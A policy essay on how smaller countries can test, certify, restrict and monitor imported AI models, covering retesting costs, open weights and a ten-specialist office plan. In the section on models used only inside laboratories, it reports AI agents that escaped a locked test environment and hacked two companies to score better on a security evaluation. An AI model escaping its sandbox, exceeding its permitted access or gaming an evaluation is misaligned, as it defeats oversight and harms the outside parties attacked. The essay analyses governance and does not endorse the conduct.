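Retesting costs less than it sounds. Reading the answers to 650 prompts takes one person about three working days. If a country follows six models and each changes every month, that comes to

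$$6\times 12\times 3=216\text{ working days a year,}$$

or roughly one full-time job. Suppose an update doubled the share of unacceptable answers from 3% to 6%. The tester would have about a 74% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would almost certainly escape, so the test can catch a bad update but can't approve a good one.

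Governments could instead certify how a developer manages changes, as the vehicle rules do with safety management systems. An embedded evaluator could see each change as it happened. The importing country would then depend less on a certificate for one version and more on the evaluator's judgement.

### Other languages and other tools

A country can learn a lot from foreign tests of what a model is able to do. If a model can find a serious flaw in a web browser in London, it can do so in Hanoi, because the browser is the same. Foreign tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are less informative, because safeguards can be weaker outside English. An importing country should focus its own testing on refusals and on whether the model knows local facts, such as which medicines the country's clinics stock.

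Tools make even the capability tests less certain. A model that can only answer questions may become much more dangerous once it can run programs, and a customer may connect it to software that the examiner never saw. No examiner can try every combination of language, task and tool. An importing government can limit the combinations, as the UAE's transport authorities do with robotaxis. For instance, it could let a model draft replies to taxpayers but not send them. Such limits work for public offices and regulated businesses, but they don't reach private users at home.

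### Who examines a national champion

The American government has strong reasons to want its AI companies to succeed. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", and the White House is wary of measures that could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Beijing has similar reasons to protect Chinese developers. The FAA left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees, and a government that regards AI as essential to its security may be even more reluctant to refuse a product.

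Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government intervened twice within about five weeks last summer to restrict or delay access to American frontier models. But a review meant to protect American security may not check whether a model would harm people in Jakarta. An importing country should find out which dangers a foreign government checked for before relying on its approval.

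Private testers have conflicts of interest too, particularly if the developer chooses and pays them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, since one reckless company could put everyone at risk.

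Rivalry between suppliers gives importing countries some help. American and Chinese researchers have good reason to publish faults in models from the other country. Each side may exaggerate, so a ministry should repeat the tests where it can. A reassuring result that two rivals reach separately is better evidence than approvals from five allies who read the same company file. University researchers can also test systems independently, as they did with tuberculosis software that its home regulator may never have examined closely.

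### Evidence too dangerous to share

A full report on how a model could help make a weapon might itself be dangerous. Trager and colleagues accept that countries with leading developers will sometimes refuse to share what they know, even when the public would benefit. They suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets a few staff members see secret intelligence under strict confidentiality rules. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining its technical basis, though other countries would have less reason to follow it.

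Much of what an importing country most wants to know could be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in those areas. Tests for hacking and biological weapons tend to be secret too.

An importing country can rely on a foreign examination without seeing the test details that would most help an attacker. It needs to know which version the examiners tested, how long they tested it, whether they could switch off the filters, and what limits they recommended. These facts would be of little use to an attacker. A laboratory that refuses to disclose them is asking for recognition rather than reliance, and a country that wants to practise reliance should treat the model as unexamined.

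Incident reports are easier to share, and some channels exist. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers sharing information about frontier risks, and the two countries are exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Amodei mentions that the United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. Neither arrangement includes the countries with the fewest experts.

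California may be more useful to these countries, because its 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety information that anyone abroad can read. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, but another country's government would need an agreement to see the details. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that how California applies the law will affect AI governance around the world.

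### Stopping access, and losing it

Indonesia and Malaysia showed that a government can block a chatbot within days. Blocking gets harder once a country depends on a model. If a health service uses one to sort urgent referrals, switching it off may hurt patients, so officials will hesitate even with good evidence of a fault. Private users can also get round a block with software that hides their location.

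Airlines had the same problem in March 2019 and dealt with it by flying other aircraft. A government can prepare by keeping a second supplier and testing the replacement in advance. India began doing this for its software security work after Washington restricted access to an American model.

A second supplier may not help if governments coordinate their restrictions. Under Trager and colleagues' proposed scheme, certified countries could withhold chips, models and finished AI products from countries without a certificate. Existing export-control groups for weapons technology have a "no undercut" policy, which makes it hard for a buyer refused by one member to find an exporter in another. If certified countries adopted a similar rule, a country whose oversight fell short could lose its main model and its backup at the same time. The proposed monitoring service would at least give a country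 without a regulator a cheaper way to qualify.

Restrictions could also affect a model that a customer already has. Suppose a bank in Kazakhstan pays a Chinese company to install a model on the bank's own servers, so that customers' data stays in the country. If China later restricted such exports, the bank might keep the model but lose its security fixes, and the model could become less safe over time.

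An export restriction is weak evidence that the supplier's government considers a model dangerous, because the government may equally be protecting an industry or putting pressure on a rival. The buyer can't easily tell the motive, so it shouldn't treat a permitted export as a safety approval either.

### Weights anyone can download

The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. OpenAI expects open models from around the world to approach today's frontier and spread widely, so importing countries will have to deal with increasingly capable ones.

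Downloadable weights meet some of the five conditions better than any online service does. The file doesn't change, so an office can calculate its checksum, a short code that identifies the file, and confirm that it has the version a foreign laboratory tested. The office can also run its own tests without anyone's permission, and no supplier can take its copy away.

But nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A car maker can repair a fleet, and xAI could change Grok for every user at once. Moonshot, which releases its models for download, can only publish a better one and hope people switch. Users can also retrain their copies to stop them from refusing requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than adding a filter, but anyone who has the material can still train the model on it.

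An importing country therefore can't make a decision about Kimi that binds everyone in its territory. It can decide what hospitals, banks and ministries may run, but it has to assume that some other people have the model and protect its computer systems accordingly.

### Models used only inside a laboratory

Safety approval usually begins when a company wants to sell a product. A laboratory can use a powerful model for its own research for months without a customer, an importer or an application for approval. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

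Such a model can cause harm in a country whose regulators have never approved it or even heard of it. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a security evaluation (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

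None of the earlier cases is a good model for regulating AI that can cause harm from abroad. Indonesia could keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace, but it can't refuse entry to software that attacks an Indonesian server from a laboratory in California. Only the government where the laboratory operates can inspect the test environment or stop the work. Amodei's plan would give the American government those powers, and Trager and colleagues' scheme would pressure countries that didn't use such powers.

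Countries without those powers can still ask for prompt warnings. If a model breaks into a company's systems in Nairobi, the developer should tell Kenya's computer emergency team within hours. An agreement between governments could require this without revealing how the model works. Ordinary security work, such as installing updates and keeping backups, also protects against attacks, whether a person or a model carries them out.

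### What ten specialists could do first

A small government office can't examine a frontier model the way a mature regulator examines a car, but it can do several useful things with the staff it has.

| Work | Specialists | Earlier case that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| List the models that public bodies use, and change the contracts | 2 | Medical devices: a ministry can act on a recall only if it knows who has the product |
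| Build a local test set and run it on new versions | 3 | Tuberculosis software: clinics can compare versions on the same X-rays |
| Question developers and read foreign assessments | 2 | The 737 MAX: a simple question could have revealed the single sensor behind MCAS |
| Permit risky uses in stages and record incidents | 2 | Abu Dhabi: supervisors left the robotaxis step by step |
| Prepare emergency orders and work with other governments | 1 | The 737 MAX and Grok: authorities acted before they understood the fault |

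The list should come first, because the office can't choose what to test until it knows what people use. Contracts can then require dated versions, notice of changes and reports of incidents abroad. A government has more influence as a customer than as a regulator of a company with no local office, though a small customer may still have to accept standard terms.

Writing the test set requires nurses, teachers and farm advisers as much as engineers, just as the Manila tuberculosis programme needed laboratory results as well as software. One specialist could run the monthly checks while two others write new questions with local professionals. The specialists should keep some questions unused, because a developer can see all the prompts sent to its service and could train a later model on them.

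The office could ask developers questions adapted from those that might have exposed MCAS. What can the model do without a person's approval? Which single failure, such as one broken filter, would let it cause serious harm? What happened when the company switched that safeguard off? A refusal to answer is a good reason to keep the model away from hospitals and power stations, even though it doesn't prove the model is dangerous.

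Permits could at first cover one clinic where a nurse approves every answer, and the office should publish how often the nurse corrects an answer.

The tenth specialist could run a drill to time how long a ministry takes to switch from its main model to the second supplier's, and could also look for partners. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers are increasingly aware of the need to cooperate, and the ten-language tests show that they can cooperate. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share a Kiswahili test set and take turns running it, while each still decides for itself what to allow.
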